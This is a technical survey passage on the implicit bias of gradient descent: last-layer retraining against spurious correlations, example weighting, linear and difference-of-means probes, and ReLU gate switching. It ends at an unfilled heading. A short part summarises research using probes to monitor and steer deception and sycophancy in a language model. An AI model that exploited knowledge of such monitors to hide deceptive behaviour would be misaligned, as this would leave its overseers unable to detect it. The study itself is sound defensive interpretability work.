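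Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, traced much of the problem to the last layer. Their ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%. The same network reached 93.7% on test images with a plain grey background, so its features did describe the bird. Even a network that saw no minority examples in training reached 94% on the grey images, compared with 38.4% on the ordinary ones.

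Their remedy, *deep feature reweighting*, has three steps. Train the network as usual, discard its last layer, and fit a new one on a small held-out set in which every group has the same number of examples. On four benchmarks, two with images and two with text, it changed the accuracies as follows:

| Dataset | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
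| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA (hair colour; gender is spurious) | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs; negation is spurious) | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments (toxicity; mentions of identity are spurious) | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The new last layer is not a max-margin separator, because Kirichenko and colleagues trained it with an L1 penalty and averaged the weights of ten fits on different balanced subsets. The penalty is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights and sets many of them to exactly zero. A max-margin separator was possible on Waterbirds. The balanced set has 532 images, 133 from each of four groups, and ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so almost any labelling is separable.

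Retraining more layers didn't help. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 93.1% after retraining either the last layer or the last two, 90.7% after retraining the last block of layers, and 35.6% after retraining everything from scratch on the small balanced set. Last-layer retraining depends on features that still contain the relevant information. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (*Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, 2024) point out that networks sometimes discard key attributes before the last layer, and they got better worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks by training the classifier on features selected from all layers.

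### Testing the max-margin explanation

In 2023 LaBonte and colleagues reported that retraining the last layer seemed to help even when the held-out set was as unbalanced as the training set. This was surprising, since the new layer saw the same spurious correlation as the old one. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, tested an explanation based on implicit bias. It runs like this:

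1. During ordinary training the features undergo neural collapse, so each class shrinks to its mean. The majority group dominates the mean, and the original last layer inherits its bias.
2. Collapse happens only on the training points. On held-out data, the features of the minority and majority groups remain spread out.
3. Gradient descent on the held-out features converges to the max-margin separator, which might ignore the spurious feature. Chaudhuri and colleagues had shown that, under conditions on the tails of the data distribution, this separator approaches the best possible worst-group accuracy as the data grow.

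Hill and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and CelebA, and BERT on CivilComments and MultiNLI. They then retrained the last layer using stochastic gradient descent without a penalty, which is much closer to the theorem's setting than deep feature reweighting is. Their results don't support the explanation.

**Collapse.** NC₁ measures collapse by comparing the spread of features within classes with the spread of the class means, and it is zero when collapse is complete. It fell in the first few epochs and then stayed roughly level. Even after more than three times the usual number of training steps, it had not approached zero on any dataset, and its value on the training set was within a factor of ten of that on held-out data.

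The measurements are noisy, though. Storing the matrices needed to compute NC₁ exactly would take about 150 gigabytes for ResNet-50, so Hill and colleagues estimated it using ten random vectors for the image datasets and three for the text datasets. They argue that the error shrinks as the number of features grows, but this assumes that the matrix has many sizeable eigenvalues. With two classes, the matrix has rank one, and the standard error of a single estimate is at least 45% with ten vectors and 82% with three. Averaging over three random seeds reduces the error somewhat. The remaining noise would probably not mask a steady fall towards zero, but it does hide smaller changes.

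They also seem to have measured the activations before the network averages them over image positions, since they list 100,352 features per image, 49 times as many as ResNet-50's last layer receives. Averaging removes some of the variation within a class, so the last layer's inputs may have been closer to collapse than the features they measured.

**Convergence to the SVM.** Hill and colleagues compared the direction of the retrained last layer with that of an SVM fitted to the same features. The two still differed after ten times the usual number of steps, as expected from the 1/log t convergence rate. However, this test used a learning rate of 0.001, a tenth of the rate in their other retraining runs, so it covered about the same gradient flow time as an ordinary run. The comparison therefore shows where ordinary retraining ends up, not what happens after much longer training.

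Slow convergence may not be the only reason for the gap. The Waterbirds held-out set has about 960 images for 2,048 features, so it is almost certainly separable. The full held-out sets for CelebA and CivilComments have far more examples than features, with about 9,900 images for 2,048 features and 22,600 comments for BERT's 768. Cover's count implies that sets of these sizes would almost certainly not be separable if their labels were random. Real labels are not random, so the sets could still be separable, but this is unlikely when labels are as noisy as "toxic". If the features are not separable, the last layer never reaches an SVM direction, however long it trains.

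If larger margins caused better robustness, groups with larger margins on the held-out set should have higher test accuracy. Across datasets and groups, the correlation between the two was lowest on CivilComments (−0.14 to 0.06) and highest on CelebA (0.46 to 0.53). This is a weak test of the margin theory because it uses three random seeds, leaves out misclassified points, and takes the raw output as the margin without dividing by the norm of the weights, so a run that ends with larger weights appears to have a larger margin.

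**Group balance** is a simpler explanation, and it held up. Hill and colleagues varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1 in both the training set and the held-out set, while keeping the total amount of data constant. Retraining gave significant gains only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. Without balancing, it did no better than ordinary training on any of the four benchmarks. After controlling for group balance and the amount of data, worst-group accuracy after retraining closely tracked that of ordinary training on Waterbirds and CivilComments, with an average correlation above 0.9. The correlation was weaker on the other benchmarks, and was only 0.35 for one of the five group ratios on CelebA.

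This also explains the earlier result. LaBonte and colleagues had retrained the last layer on Waterbirds with validation data, which are better balanced than the training data, and on CelebA and CivilComments their class-balancing method had weakened the baseline network. Balance doesn't quite explain everything, since three combinations of balancing methods beat every ordinarily trained network by at least one standard deviation. Hill and colleagues got matching results on Waterbirds and CelebA with Swin-Tiny, a transformer, so the pattern isn't specific to convolutional networks.

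### Weighting examples instead of removing them

One can balance a dataset by deleting majority examples or by giving minority examples a larger weight in the loss. If the features are separable, training can converge to a different classifier under each method. The max-margin separator depends on which points are present, so deleting a support vector can move it. Weighting a point by 100, or including 100 copies of it, leaves the SVM constraints unchanged.

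As the previous section showed, a weight c on a point only shifts its output by log c under the exponential loss. The proof of the theorem shows where this shift ends up. Suppose that the last layer behaves like v̂ log t + ṽ for a constant vector ṽ, and that point n has weight cₙ. The gradient-flow equation then requires

cₙ exp(−ṽ·hₙ) = αₙ for every support vector,

where αₙ are the KKT weights, the coefficients that express v̂ as a combination of the support vectors. The weights cₙ affect only ṽ, which stays fixed while v̂ log t grows.

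The same equation shows which weights make training converge fastest. If cₙ is proportional to αₙ, every support vector has the same value of ṽ·hₙ, so ṽ can point along v̂ and the slow 1/log t term disappears. On the lopsided layer from the previous section, v̂ = (1, 2) and the KKT weights are 1 for x₁ and 4 for x₂. Gradient flow from the origin on the exponential loss gives the following after t = 1,000,000:

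| Weights on x₁ and x₂ | v | Angle between v and v̂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | (13.8, 24.9) | 2.5° |
| 4 and 1 | (15.2, 24.9) | 4.9° |
| 1 and 4 | (13.8, 27.6) | 0° |

In the last row, v points along v̂ from the start of training. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved a general version. Their bound on the distance from the max-margin direction shrinks like 1/log t for any example weights, but its constant grows with the mismatch between those weights and the KKT weights. Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, extended the analysis to weights that change during training, as long as each converges to a positive value.

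Before most of this theory was developed, Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs with class weights from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs, but after 1,000 epochs the effect had vanished. Networks trained with different class weights agreed on 82% of test images, compared with 78% for networks trained with the same class weights but different random seeds. The effect also faded when they fine-tuned BERT to detect paraphrases, but this took over 100 epochs, and practitioners usually fine-tune BERT for three or four.

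Byrd and Lipton trained every layer, so the theorem for frozen features doesn't cover their networks. Their other findings still match what it predicts for a last layer. Removing examples from one class did change the final classifier. An L2 penalty, equivalent here to weight decay, restored part of the effect of the importance weights. Dropout did not restore it. Dropout switches off random units during training but does not limit the norm of the network's weights. Batch normalisation also seemed to preserve some of the effect in a residual network, and they could not explain why.

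So where do weights make a lasting difference?

**Weight decay.** With a penalty λ‖v‖², the equation for the minimiser becomes

2λv = Σₙ cₙ exp(−v·hₙ) hₙ,

so the weights cₙ change where the last layer stops. Take the horizontal layer, where v̂ = (1, 1), with λ = 0.01. Without weights, the minimiser is (2.9, 2.9). A weight of 100 on x₁ turns it into (6.6, 2.9), about 22 degrees away from v̂, and further training doesn't undo this. Byrd and Lipton found the dependence on λ awkward for practitioners, because the effect of a given weight then depends on an unrelated setting.

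**Stopping early.** Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four classes of handwritten digits, two with 100 examples and two with 10. With the ordinary loss, the network separated the two large classes by step 40, large from small classes by step 150, and the two small classes from each other at step 183. With a re-weighted loss, it had learned all these distinctions about equally well by step 70. For a simplified model with a squared loss, in which both the features and the last layer are free variables, they proved that the time needed to learn each distinction is inversely proportional to a singular value of the label matrix. The singular values for large classes are about √R times those for small ones, where R is the ratio of class sizes. Weights proportional to one over the square root of class size roughly even out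 the learning times and leave the endpoint of training unchanged.

When the features are not separable, the loss has a finite minimiser that depends on the example weights, as Xu and colleagues also showed. This is probably the usual case when people retrain a last layer on a large held-out set. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (Qiao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) makes the related point that freezing the earlier layers limits the model's capacity and so makes weighted losses more useful.

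How large should the weights be? The textbook answer is the ratio of class sizes, so a class with 20% of the data gets a weight of 4. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, showed that this is too small when the number of features d is comparable to the number of examples n. For Gaussian features and the squared loss, with δ = d/n and a minority share π, the weight that gives both classes the same error is

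ρ = r + (r − 1) δ/(2π − δ), where r = (1 − π)/π.

With π = 0.2 and one feature for every five examples, r is 4 but ρ is 7. The required weight ρ goes to infinity as δ approaches 2π, and beyond 2π no weight equalises the errors. Stromberg and colleagues also retrained the last layer of an image network on CelebA and CIFAR-10 with the cross-entropy loss, and found that smaller retraining sets needed larger weights, as the formula predicts.

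### Linear probes

A *linear probe* is a linear classifier trained on a network's internal activations to test whether they encode some property. For example, to probe a language model for truth, researchers run true and false statements through it, record the activation vector at a chosen layer for each statement's last token, and fit a logistic regression to predict which statements are true. The weight vector then serves as a candidate "truth direction". People monitor a model by projecting new activations onto such directions, and *steer* it by adding them to its activations while it generates text.

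Activation vectors are long and labelled datasets are often small, so the data are often trivially separable. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, trained probes for 148 visual concepts, such as "dog" and "building", on a late layer of ResNet-50. Each probe had 50 images with the concept and 50 without. All 148 concepts were perfectly linearly separable on the training images. By Cover's count, the same images would also be separable with random labels, so this result is not evidence that the network represents these concepts.

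Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues used no penalty, so plain gradient descent would turn their probes towards the max-margin direction. But they fitted the probes with scikit-learn, whose default solver for logistic regression is L-BFGS, which estimates the curvature of the loss and stops when the gradient is small enough. Soudry and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover that solver. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also note that Adam leads to noticeably different probes, in line with its bias towards a different margin.

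The probes averaged 81% accuracy on new images, and much of this accuracy came from spurious correlations. For a horse probe, for example, the researchers collected 50 images without horses that it had wrongly flagged, then trained a second probe to distinguish them from other images without horses. These second probes detected their concepts with 74% accuracy on average, even though their training images did not contain those concepts. Their directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.62 with those of the original probes.

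### Difference-of-means probes

A simpler probe requires no training. Its direction is the mean activation of the positive examples minus the mean activation of the negative ones. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) call this *mass-mean probing* and report that it identifies truth directions in language models better than other linear probes do.

The two directions can differ a lot, even on data that both classify perfectly. Suppose a concept adds (2, 2) to the activations when it is present and (−2, −2) when it is absent, and an unrelated feature adds either (1, 2) or (−1, −2). The positive examples are then (1, 0) and (3, 4), and the negative examples are (−1, 0) and (−3, −4). The difference of means is (4, 4), which is the direction of the concept, because the unrelated feature is equally common in both classes and cancels out.

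The max-margin direction is (1, 0), 45 degrees from (4, 4). Its only support vectors are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so (3, 4) and (−3, −4) don't affect it. As a detector, it has a larger margin than (4, 4), 1 compared with 0.71. But adding a multiple of (1, 0) to a negative example changes only the first coordinate, while adding (4, 4) turns the negative examples into the two positive ones, (−3, −4) into (1, 0) and (−1, 0) into (3, 4).

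The example favours the difference of means because the unrelated feature is independent of the label. If that feature occurred more often in positive examples, the difference of means would include it too.

L2 regularisation moves a logistic probe between these two directions. At v = 0, the logistic loss gives every point the same slope, −1/2, so with classes of equal size the gradient points along the difference of means. A strong penalty keeps v close to zero, where this remains nearly true. As the penalty weakens, the direction turns towards the max-margin separator. For the four points above, minimising the sum of the logistic losses plus λ‖v‖² gives:

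| λ | Angle between the probe and (1, 0) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 41° |
| 1 | 25° |
| 0.1 | 5° |
| 0.01 | 0.3° |

Early stopping has a similar effect because the first step of gradient descent from the origin is along the difference of means. Two researchers who both report a "logistic regression probe" may therefore have measured quite different directions.

The gap also appears in large language models, not only in toy examples. Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, trained probes to tell rhetorical questions from sincere ones in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. The cosine similarity between the difference-of-means direction and the trained probes was mostly below 0.7 on questions from Twitter and about 0.5 on questions from Reddit. Logistic regression and a linear SVM gave almost identical directions because the logistic and hinge losses have similar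 minimisers on such data. The max-margin theorem does not explain this agreement, since Yao and colleagues first reduced the activations to 64 dimensions and the classes overlapped, so there was no hard-margin separator to converge to.

The more useful direction seems to depend on the task. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared the two directions on Llama-3.1-8B for deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim). They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. On data unlike the training set, the best logistic probe beat the best difference-of-means probe for deception (0.72 against 0.70) and for high-stakes situations (0.77 against 0.74). But the difference-of-means direction was better at shifting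 the model's own judgement of a conversation for both behaviours.

The order reversed for sycophancy. A difference-of-means probe detected it best, with an AUROC of 0.88, and a logistic probe that learned which tokens to attend to steered best. Bajwa and Poesio suspect that much of this is due to their dataset, where sycophantic and honest replies differed mainly in the final words, so averaging over all tokens diluted the difference.

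Their standard logistic probes used an L2 penalty with λ = 10 on standardised activations, a setting taken from earlier work on detecting deception. The difference of means was therefore compared with a regularised direction that lies somewhere between it and the max-margin separator. How close that direction is to the max-margin separator depends on the number of examples and on whether the software sums or averages the loss, so the results provide little evidence about how an unregularised max-margin probe would perform.

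## Training one hidden layer while the ReLU gates stay fixed

Training a hidden layer with every other layer frozen is harder to analyse than training the last layer, because ReLU units can switch on or off as the trained weights change. Between switches, the output is still linear in those weights. Soudry and colleagues used this linearity to extend their theorem to hidden layers in Corollary 8.

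### The effective input

Take a network with L layers of weights and train only W_l. For an input x, let h be the vector that enters layer l. It is x itself if l = 1 and otherwise the output of the layer below, and it stays constant because the layers below are frozen. With the gates as diagonal matrices, the output is

u = W_L D_{L−1} W_{L−1} ⋯ W_{l+1} D_l W_l h

Everything to the left of W_l multiplies out to a single row vector δᵀ, so

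u = δᵀ W_l h = Σᵢⱼ δᵢ hⱼ (W_l)ᵢⱼ

The vector δ is the *backward signal*. Its i-th entry is the rate at which u changes with the input to ReLU unit i, and it is zero if that unit is off. The output is therefore the inner product of w, the trained weights listed row by row, and the *effective input* x̃, the products δᵢhⱼ listed in the same order. While the gates stay fixed, training layer l is logistic regression on the effective inputs x̃ₙ, one for each training point. For the last layer, δ is 1 and x̃ is the feature vector h.

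A small network with three layers of weights illustrates the formula. Let x = (1, 2), let W₁ have rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), let W₂ have rows (1, 0) and (2, 1), and let W₃ = (3, −1). The first hidden layer receives (3, −1), and its ReLUs output (3, 0). The second hidden layer outputs (3, 6), so the network's output is u = 9 − 6 = 3.

| Trained layer | h | δ | Effective input x̃ | Weights w | x̃·w |
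|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W₁ | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 2, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1, −1) | 3 |
| W₂ | (3, 0) | (3, −1) | (9, 0, −3, 0) | (1, 0, 2, 1) | 3 |
| W₃ | (3, 6) | 1 | (3, 6) | (3, −1) | 3 |

Raising the first entry of W₁ from 1 to 2 raises x̃·w to 4, matching a forward pass. But changing the second row of the original W₁ from (1, −1) to (1, 0) turns on the unit that was off. The network's output drops to 2, while the old effective input still gives 3. The correct effective input is now (1, 2, −1, −2).

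### What Corollary 8 assumes

The corollary covers gradient descent on W_l alone, with an exponential-tailed loss. If the loss goes to zero and no gate switches after some time t₀, the weights converge in direction to the solution of

minimise ‖w‖² subject to yₙ x̃ₙ·w ≥ 1 for every n.

After t₀ the loss is exactly that of a linear classifier on the points x̃ₙ. Because the loss goes to zero, the trained weights eventually classify every x̃ₙ correctly, so these points are separable. The theorem for linear classifiers holds from any starting point, so it applies from t₀ onward.

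The assumptions are less innocent than they look:

- **Only one layer trains.** If a second layer moves, then δ or h moves with it and the effective inputs are no longer fixed.
- **The loss goes to zero.** For a linear classifier on separable data this is a theorem. For a hidden layer it can fail, as the running example will show.
- **The gates stop switching on the training points.** Frozen layers below W_l keep their gates, so only the gates from layer l upwards can switch. When the last layer trains, none of them can.

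Soudry and colleagues note that the proof also works for other piecewise-linear activations, such as max-pooling and the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small constant instead of setting them to zero. The corollary has no bias terms, but adding frozen ones doesn't change the limiting direction. With the gates fixed, they add a constant to the output on each point, which acts like a weight on that example.

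### The running example with one trained layer

Return to the points x₁ = (1, 1/4) and x₂ = (−1, 1/4), both labelled +1, and a network with two hidden units whose output weights are frozen at 1:

u = σ(w₁·x) + σ(w₂·x)

Suppose the first unit starts on for both points and the second starts off for both. The second unit has zero gradient, so it never moves. The first acts as a linear classifier on the inputs, so by the linear theorem it converges in direction to (0, 4). If w₁ = (a, b), its outputs on the two points are b/4 + a and b/4 − a. Gradient flow shrinks |a| and raises b, so the smaller output only grows and the unit's gates stay on. All the assumptions of Corollary 8 therefore hold from the start, and the limit has squared norm 16.

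The same network can do much better. Let w₁ = (16/17, 4/17) and w₂ = (−16/17, 4/17). The first unit is then on for x₁ only and the second for x₂ only, each output is exactly 1, and the squared norm is 32/17, or about 1.9. The margin rises from 0.25 to 0.73. Gradient flow finds this solution too, if it starts with the right gates:

| Unit 1 starts on for | Unit 2 starts on for | What happens to the gates | Limit of w₁ and w₂ | Squared norm |
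|---|---|---|---|---|
| both points | neither | never switch | (0, 4) and (0, 0) | 16 |
| both points | both points (equal weights) | never switch | (0, 2) and (0, 2) | 8 |
| x₁ | x₂ | never switch | (16/17, 4/17) and (−16/17, 4/17) | 1.9 |
| both points | x₂ | unit 1 turns off for x₂ | the same as the row above | 1.9 |
| x₁ | x₁ | never switch | none, since the loss on x₂ never falls | none |

Soudry and colleagues write the constraint as yₙuₙ(w) ≥ 1, where uₙ(w) is the network's output. If the gates could change with w, the minimum would be 1.9 in every row, but the proof computes uₙ(w) with the gates fixed at their final pattern. Training therefore maximises the margin only for that pattern, and the corollary doesn't determine which pattern training will reach.

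The loss is also non-convex in the weights of a hidden layer, as Soudry and colleagues point out. The solution in the third row and the same solution with its two units swapped both have output 1 on each point and a total logistic loss of 0.63. Halfway between them, both units have weights (0, 4/17), each output is only 2/17, and the loss is 1.27. A convex function is never higher at the midpoint than at both ends. The problem is convex for each fixed gate pattern, but not when the gates can change.

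Vardi and colleagues, who introduced the two points for a network with both layers trained, note that the gap between the limit and the best solution can be arbitrarily large, and the same is true here. For points (1, c) and (−1, c), the first row has squared norm 1/c² and the third has 2/(1 + c²). At c = 1/100 these are 10,000 and about 2.

The first row requires one unit to start on for both points and the other to start off for both, which has about a 1.2% chance if both units begin in random directions. Failure to fit the data is far more common. The inner product of x₁ and x₂ is negative, so every update from one point lowers a unit's input on the other. If both units start off for a point, neither can ever turn on for it. This happens in 49% of random starts with two units but only 0.2% with ten, which is one reason wide networks fit their training data so easily.

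### Which gate patterns can last

The fourth row shows a gate switching during training, and the theorem for linear classifiers explains why it must. Suppose the gates did stay as they were at the start. The weights would then behave like ŵ log t plus a residual that is bounded for almost all data, where ŵ solves the SVM for those gates. The input to unit i on a training point would be

(ŵᵢ·h) log t + a bounded term

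with ŵᵢ the part of ŵ that belongs to unit i. In the fourth row, ŵ₁ is about (0.77, 0.92), so ŵ₁·x₂ is about −0.54. The first unit's input on x₂ would go to minus infinity while its gate stayed on, which is impossible.

The same calculation tests any gate pattern in the trained layer. If ŵᵢ·h is positive wherever the gate is on and negative wherever it is off, the gate inputs grow in magnitude like log t, and the pattern gets steadily harder to change. If any sign is wrong, training must eventually leave the pattern. If ŵᵢ·h is exactly zero, the log t term vanishes and the smaller terms decide the gate. Some of the trouble comes from this last case, even though an exact zero sounds like a coincidence.

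### Data on which the gates provably settle

Endless switching cannot happen on *orthogonally separable* data, where any two points with the same label have a positive inner product and any two with different labels have a zero or negative one. This condition is much stronger than linear separability, since every training point, multiplied by its label, could serve as a separator for the rest. The two-point example is not orthogonally separable because its points share a label but have an inner product of −15/16.

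With only the first layer training, a short argument shows that the gates settle. Consider a unit with frozen output weight a. One step of gradient descent adds

η a Σₙ sₙ yₙ xₙ

to its weights, where the sum runs over the points for which the unit is on and sₙ > 0 is the steepness of the loss on point n. Its input on another point x_m therefore changes by η a Σₙ sₙ yₙ (xₙ·x_m). On orthogonally separable data, every yₙ(xₙ·x_m) is either zero or has the same sign as y_m. The input on x_m thus moves in one direction for the whole of training: upwards if a and y_m have the same sign, downwards if they don't. Each gate can switch at most once, and a network with k hidden units and N points can have at most kN switches in total, whatever the step size.

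In *The Inductive Bias of ReLU Networks on Orthogonally Separable Data*, Phuong and Lampert (2021) proved a stronger result for two-layer networks that train both layers by gradient flow from very small weights. While the weights are still tiny, each unit either turns off permanently or moves towards one of two gate patterns, in which it is on for either all the positive points or all the negative points. Their Lemma 3 shows that a unit never leaves its pattern after reaching it. The network then splits into two linear networks that don't interact, and each converges to the max-margin vector of its own class. Apart from the conditions on the data and the small starting weights, nearly all the proof's assumptions seem to be there for convenience. In an experiment with 100 units, 500 synthetic points, finite steps and random mini-batches, most units ended up with a correlation above 0.9 with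 the predicted direction.

In *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks*, Min, Zhu and Vidal (2025) extended the analysis to more than two classes and reported that some simple real data are nearly orthogonally separable.

The closest match to Corollary 8 comes from Kou, Chen and Gu (2023), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Two-layer ReLU and Leaky ReLU Networks*. They froze the output weights and trained only the first layer, using ordinary gradient descent on the logistic loss. They assume the data are *nearly orthogonal*, meaning that the squared length of every input exceeds the largest inner product between two inputs by a factor proportional to the number of points. For the leaky ReLU, they proved that the gates reach a stable state and that the loss falls like 1/t. They also proved that all training points approach the same margin, so every point is a support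 vector in the limit.

Kou and colleagues assumed that the weights converge in direction and concluded that the limit is a KKT point. But their theorem establishes the two hard assumptions of Corollary 8, that the loss goes to zero and that the gates eventually stop changing. Since only one layer trains, the corollary then implies that the weights do converge in direction, at least for small enough steps, and that the limit is the max-margin solution for the final gates.

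The near-orthogonality condition limits the number of training points. Random Gaussian inputs in d dimensions have squared length about d and inner products of order √d, so the condition holds for only about √d points, up to logarithmic factors. An image dataset with 60,000 images of 784 pixels each is far from satisfying the condition.

Width also helps keep the gates fixed. In *Bias-Only Training Dynamics in ReLU Networks*, Chaudhari and Moura (2026) froze all the weights of a one-hidden-layer network and trained only the hidden units' biases. With fixed gates, this is again a linear problem, and each point's effective input is its gate pattern, up to signs and a scale factor. In a network with m hidden units, each bias moves by at most an amount proportional to 1/√m over a fixed training time. Only units whose input starts that close to zero can switch, so at most about √m of them do for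 each training point, and the share of switched gates shrinks like 1/√m.

That bound doesn't apply to the limit in Corollary 8, because it is for the squared loss and a fixed training time, and its constant grows with that time. Under the logistic loss the trained weights grow without bound, so at any given width they eventually move further than the bound can control. The argument therefore shows that a wide network has few switches early in training, but not that the switches eventually stop.

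### Measurements in ordinary networks

For ReLU networks in general, nobody has proved that the gates eventually stop switching. Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Two Training Clocks in Grokking via Deep Linear Network Theory*, use the same reduction to a linear model to study *grokking*, in which a network fits its training data early and generalises much later. They state that the reduction is exact during any stretch of training in which no gate switches, but they assume, rather than prove, that a given run enters such a stretch.

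The broadest measurements come from Pérez-Corral, Fernández-Hernández and colleagues (2026), in *Regime Change Hypothesis*. They trained 18 combinations of model and dataset, from small fully connected networks to convolutional networks and Transformers. After every batch, they recorded the average absolute change in the weights and the share of gates that had flipped since the previous batch. In the Transformers, they tracked only the gates in the feed-forward blocks. They report that, overall, gate changes die down about three times earlier than weight updates.

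The statistic behind this claim is less direct than it sounds. Pérez-Corral and colleagues smoothed each curve, rescaled it to run from roughly 0 to 1, and took its average height over the run. They then divided the average for the weights by the average for the gates. The ratio compares how much of each curve's activity came late, and it isn't a ratio of stopping times, as they acknowledge. Its mean was 3.85, but the spread was wide:

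| Networks | Ratio of weight activity to gate activity |
|---|---|
| Fully connected, four datasets | 0.71 to 1.23 |
| Convolutional, seven combinations | 1.12 to 3.6 |
| Transformers on text, four combinations | 1.7 to 12 |
| Transformers on images, three combinations | 7.2 to 11 |

Four Transformers account for more than half of the total, and without them the mean is about 2.1. The fully connected networks, which are the closest to the theory, show almost no difference, and on MNIST (images of handwritten digits) the gates were slower than the weights.

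The rescaling also hides how often gates still flip late in training. A network in which 5% of the gates flip after every batch would score close to zero if 5% was its minimum. Corollary 8 needs the number of flips to reach zero and stay there on every training point. Pérez-Corral and colleagues checked a small fixed set of validation examples, stopped training early, and usually trained with weight decay, which keeps the weights from growing to infinity. They make no claim about infinite time, but they do prove that, for almost all weights and inputs, a small enough change in the weights flips no gates. How small depends on how close the nearest gate is to switching. The study is therefore decent evidence that most gate changes happen early, but weak evidence that the gates ever settle as the corollary requires.

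### Gates that never settle

Gradient descent can also keep gates moving by overshooting. The *sharpness* of the loss is its largest curvature, the top eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives. On a quadratic loss with curvature λ, each step of size η multiplies the distance to the minimum by |1 − ηλ|, so gradient descent diverges if λ exceeds 2/η. Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that when each step uses the full dataset, a neural network's sharpness typically rises until it hovers around 2/η. The loss then goes up and down from step to step while falling over longer stretches. The proofs for gradient flow don't cover this state, called the *edge of stability*.

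Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data*, analysed a network small enough to follow through this regime. The data are three points on a line, x = −1, 0 and 1, with labels +1, −1 and +1, which no linear classifier can separate. The network has two hidden units with output weights frozen at 1:

f(x) = σ(wx + b) + σ(−wx + b) + g

Any weights that fit the data satisfy |w| > |b|. In that region, each endpoint activates exactly one unit, and the middle point activates both units if b > 0 and neither if b ≤ 0. In the coordinates (|w|, b, g), both endpoints have the effective input (1, 1, 1), while the middle point's effective input depends on the sign of b.

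Testing the two patterns as above gives a striking result:

| Gates on the middle point | Effective input, with its label | SVM solution if these gates lasted |
|---|---|---|
| both off (b ≤ 0) | (0, 0, −1) | (1, 1, −1) |
| both on (b > 0) | (0, −2, −1) | (4/3, −2/3, 1/3) |

By the theorem, b would go to plus infinity if it stayed at or below zero, and to minus infinity if it stayed above zero. Neither can last, so the gates on the middle point switch forever as long as training keeps fitting the data. Smaller steps shrink the swings of b around zero but don't end them.

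The weights converge in direction anyway. Nguyen and colleagues proved that, for any constant step size that keeps the weights in the region |w| > |b|,

(|w|, b, g) = (2, 0, −1) log t + a constant vector + a term that goes to zero.

The vector (2, 0, −1) is the max-margin solution for all three effective inputs, including whichever one is not currently in use. Its middle coordinate is zero, so b grows more slowly than log t, and in fact converges to zero. The theorem still holds here without settled gates, but its margin problem has to include every effective input that keeps recurring. The proof relies heavily on the model being small. For two units with separate weights, Nguyen and colleagues proved convergence of the loss only for starting points already close to the max-margin direction.

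They then looked for the same behaviour on real images, training a network with 16 hidden units to tell handwritten threes from fives, using 256 MNIST images and 10,000 full-batch steps of size 0.1. One run kept the output weights frozen at ±1/4, which is the setting of Corollary 8 plus hidden biases. It reached 100% training accuracy and 95.2% test accuracy, and its loss fell roughly like 1/t. For one image of each digit, they examined the gates over the last 150 steps, and both images' gate patterns changed at all 149 transitions. The three went through 56 distinct patterns and the five through 25, but every pattern that either image showed in the last 1,000 steps had already appeared for that image in the 4,000 before. A second run with a trainable output layer behaved similarly.

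These images are not typical, because Nguyen and colleagues picked the ones that had switched most often earlier in training. They also used only one random seed per setting, and 10,000 steps can't show that switching continues forever. Still, the run is a clear counterexample to the idea that gates settle soon after a network fits its data.

The late switching probably comes from the jump in the gradient when a gate switches, which also keeps b swinging around zero in the three-point model, rather than from overshooting in the classical sense. The second derivative of the logistic loss on a point is smaller than the loss itself, so while the gates are fixed and only one layer trains, the sharpness is at most the average of loss times ‖x̃‖². At the end of the frozen-output run the loss was 0.00056. Even if every pixel in every image were white, the sharpness would be at most 3.5, far below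 the overshooting threshold of 2/η = 20.

Once a network fits the data, its gates also seem to switch only among patterns that allow a perfect classifier. Nguyen and colleagues checked this in a separate experiment with 30 networks trained on fours and sevens. All 15 networks with frozen output weights fitted the data within 32 steps and visited only such patterns from then on. Eight of the 15 with a trainable output layer did the same, and in the other seven every hidden unit became inactive. It is an open problem whether the weights of these larger networks also converge to a max-margin solution over their recurring gate patterns.

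## Training every layer when the gates are frozen or absent

With one layer training and the gates fixed, a network's output is linear in the trained weights. If every layer trains, the output contains products of trained weights, so it is not linear in them even if no gate ever switches. The simplest network with this problem has no gates at all. A *deep linear network* leaves out the ReLUs and computes

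u = W_L ⋯ W₂ W₁ x = β·x

where β, the *overall predictor*, is the product of all the weight matrices, written as a vector. Depth adds nothing to what such a network can compute, since β is always an ordinary linear classifier. Depth only changes how gradient descent moves β.

### How the layers line up

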